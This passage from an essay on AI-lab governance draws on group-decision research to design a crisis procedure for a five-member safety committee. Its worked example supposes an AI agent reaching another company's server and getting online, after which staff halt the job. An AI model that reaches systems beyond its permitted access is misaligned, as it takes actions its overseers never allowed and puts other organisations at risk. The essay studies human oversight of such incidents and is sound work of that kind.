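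Disagreement may help, though the evidence conflicts. Stasser and Titus split members between two wrong candidates, expecting the argument to lead them to A, but it didn't. All seven groups that did find A when information was divided among members included at least two people who favored A from the start. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later tested 135 three-person groups in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved the problem, and groups that began divided did better. Both results strengthen the case for a second technical expert on the SSC, because a lone expert who is right may still lose the argument.

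### Groupthink and threat rigidity

Commentators often explain a board's blunder as groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in 1972 to account for disasters such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that a close-knit group will value agreement over accuracy when it is under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who makes his own preference known. Its members then decide badly because they keep their doubts to themselves, think the group is invulnerable and shield it from unwelcome facts.

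Janis's theory of groupthink is famous but has limited empirical support. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Case studies gave the theory some support, but researchers usually picked cases that had ended badly, and they sometimes found groupthink where most of Janis's conditions were missing. Experiments found little effect from how much members liked one another, and usually little from threat. Few experiments found that groups under Janis's conditions made worse decisions, and no study confirmed the full sequence from conditions to symptoms to failure.

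One part of the theory did hold up. Groups discussed less when their leaders restricted discussion. This is unsurprising, but a chair can act on it by speaking last. The rest of the theory fits the SSC poorly, because five busy people who meet occasionally are not a close-knit group. It fits OpenAI's executives better, since they spent the summer of 2026 together dealing with one incident after another.

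In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people, groups and organizations all react to threat by taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on what they already know how to do. A committee showing this threat rigidity would hear from two executives instead of ten engineers, leave matters to the chair and do whatever it did last time.

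Staw and colleagues based this on a review of earlier research. A later study, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats affected organizations' behavior as the theory predicted. But in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have used the theory widely without keeping to its assumptions, and still need to clarify which threats make people rigid and under what conditions.

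A familiar response can also be the right one. Firefighters practice theirs so they can carry it out without much thought. But most boards are used to approving what management proposes, so an oversight body has good reason to rehearse a different response before it needs one.

### Deciding fast without deciding blindly

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) found that quick decisions did not require less information or fewer people, which makes threat rigidity harder to excuse. The study covered eight microcomputer companies, whose top managers Eisenhardt's team interviewed in 1984 and 1985. All eight faced large decisions, such as whether to change strategy or develop a new product. These decisions took an average of 2.8 months at four of the companies and 14 months at the other four.

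The fast teams used more information than the slow ones. They tracked current figures such as daily orders, cash and engineering schedules, whereas one slow team spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. The fast teams also weighed several options at once. A company that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed cash and considered a partnership, a share sale, bank loans and venture capital. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with another. The slow teams typically examined one option for months and had no alternative when it failed.

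Concentrating power in the chief executive did not reliably speed up decisions, and some autocratic chief executives were slow. Fast chief executives listened to the whole team but relied especially on one or two very experienced advisers. One new chief executive who had no such adviser hired a 55-year-old consultant who had also been a chief executive. All the fast teams tried to reach agreement. If they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often together with the manager most concerned. An executive on a slow team that insisted on consensus said that it "essentially gave everyone veto power". That team argued for a year and settled the question only after several opponents had left the company.

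Eisenhardt studied eight companies and did not test her conclusions on any others. She calls the evidence that fast decisions led to better performance "tenuous". Her subjects were full-time managers who worked with their companies' figures every day, and even their fastest decisions took about six weeks. A part-time committee can copy some of their methods, such as comparing options side by side, but it will not get their feel for the business by meeting once a quarter.

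In *Boards, CEOs, and Surviving a Financial Crisis*, Dowell, Shackell and Stuart (2011) examined which publicly traded internet companies failed between 2000 and 2002, when the internet bubble collapsed. Smaller and more independent boards were more valuable to companies in financial distress. So were powerful chief executives, presumably because they could react faster.

The result about boards is encouraging for a body like the SSC, but the result about chief executives is awkward because part of the SSC's job is to restrain a powerful one. Success in the study means that the company survives, though, and a developer could survive by releasing a model it should have held back. The finding still supports letting staff stop work at once and leaving the decision to resume to the slower committee.

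### A crisis procedure for five people

Suppose an AI agent reaches another company's server on a Friday evening. Staff have stopped the job, and the head of safety has paused other frontier training for 72 hours. Management thinks it has found the fault and wants to resume everything on Monday morning. The committee could follow these rules.

| Step | Rule | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
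| Convening | Any one member may call a video meeting at four hours' notice | Inference from Stasser and Titus: one member may hold the decisive fact |
| Quorum | Three of five, with three votes needed for any measure longer than 72 hours | Arithmetic on availability, and judgment |
| Separate counsel | The committee's own lawyer attends throughout | Mostly judgment, with slight support from Eisenhardt on experienced advisers |
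| Evidence | Two members go through the logs with the committee's staff before they hear management's briefing | The majority-vote arithmetic |
| Written judgments | Each member writes down an estimate, which stays sealed until the facts are out | Experiments on revealing preferences early |
| Facts | Each member in turn reports what the others may not know, and the chair goes last | Winquist and Larson |
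| The other side | One member argues against the view that is winning | Experiments on assigned advocacy |
| Options | The committee compares at least three | Eisenhardt |
| Interim measures | The wider pause expires after 14 days unless the committee renews it | Judgment alone |
| Record | The secretary writes down the reasons within 24 hours | Judgment alone |

A single member can call the meeting because the person who knows a worrying fact may be the only one worried. A member could misuse this power, but an unnecessary meeting takes up only one evening for five people. Meeting by video should do little harm. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups communicating by computer were as good as groups in one room at sharing facts that only one member knew and at making decisions, though another review concluded that online teams have trouble using the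 information they share.

A quorum of three is a compromise between meeting quickly and involving more of the board. If each of the five members has an 80% chance of being reachable within four hours, at least three will be available 94% of the time, at least four 74%, and all five only 33%. These figures assume that members are unavailable for unrelated reasons, so they are too high for a holiday weekend. With only three members present, two could outvote the third, so anything longer than a short pause should need three votes. If one of the three has to recuse, another member has to join.

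The lawyer should be someone the members already know. The advisers in Eisenhardt's study had often worked with the chief executive before, and a stranger who joins an emergency call will first have to learn who everyone is. But those advisers were experienced managers, not lawyers, and their job was to help a chief executive decide. No study cited here tests whether separate counsel improves a committee's decisions. The argument for it is that management's lawyers don't represent the committee.

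Sealing the written judgments matters as much as writing them. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, report four experiments in which groups that began by learning one another's preferences were less likely to solve a hidden profile. Members who knew their colleagues' preferences paid less attention to the information that followed. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions start with members learning one another's preferences. Preparing notes should also help. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of the research, reports that people are more likely to mention facts only they know if someone asks them to recall the relevant information before the meeting.

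A member who has written "restart" may feel bound to defend it, so the committee should instead ask each member for a probability, such as the chance that an agent will get online again within a month of the restart, and for the fact that would most change their mind. Suppose the five estimates are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%. A show of hands might have produced four votes to one for restarting, and the majority might have been impatient with the dissenter. The estimates show that one member sees the risk very differently, and the others can ask why before anybody votes.

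If the committee is already divided, the real dissenter can argue the other side. If all five estimates are close together, the chair should assign someone to argue against them. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, found that groups using an advocacy procedure brought out more facts, both shared and unshared, than groups in free discussion. More facts do not guarantee a better choice, and an assigned opponent can be unconvincing or irritating. The job should rotate so that no one gets a reputation for it.

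On Monday's question, the committee could compare restarting everything, restarting only jobs that have no route to the internet, and continuing the pause. Seeing all three makes the middle option obvious, but members would have overlooked it if they had only been asked to approve a full restart. If members still disagree after a fixed time, they vote. Waiting for everyone to agree would let the most reluctant member block a decision, or give the most impatient executive a reason to go ahead without one.

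The expiry date applies only to the wider pause. The job that went wrong stays stopped until the committee approves its restart, so executives cannot resume it by waiting. The time limit makes it easier for members to vote for a wider pause on thin evidence, since an unnecessary one will end after two weeks. But tired members may let a necessary pause lapse, so the secretary should put the renewal on the agenda three days before it is due.

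The committee's written record of a decision should list the facts it relied on, the options it rejected and each member's estimates before and after the discussion. When OpenAI's staff demanded an explanation in November 2023, the directors had little they could show anyone. The record could become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers will probably want it short. It should still contain the estimates, because after a few years the committee could compare them with what happened and learn whose judgment to trust on which subject.

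Most of the ten steps take minutes. Once the two early readers have finished with the logs, members could spend 15 minutes writing, 40 reporting facts, 30 arguing and 20 choosing, for a total of less than two hours. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps that work separately in a laboratory may interfere with each other. The committee could test it twice a year on an old incident, with the outcome removed and one important fact given to only one member. If that fact never comes up in the discussion, the procedure needs fixing.
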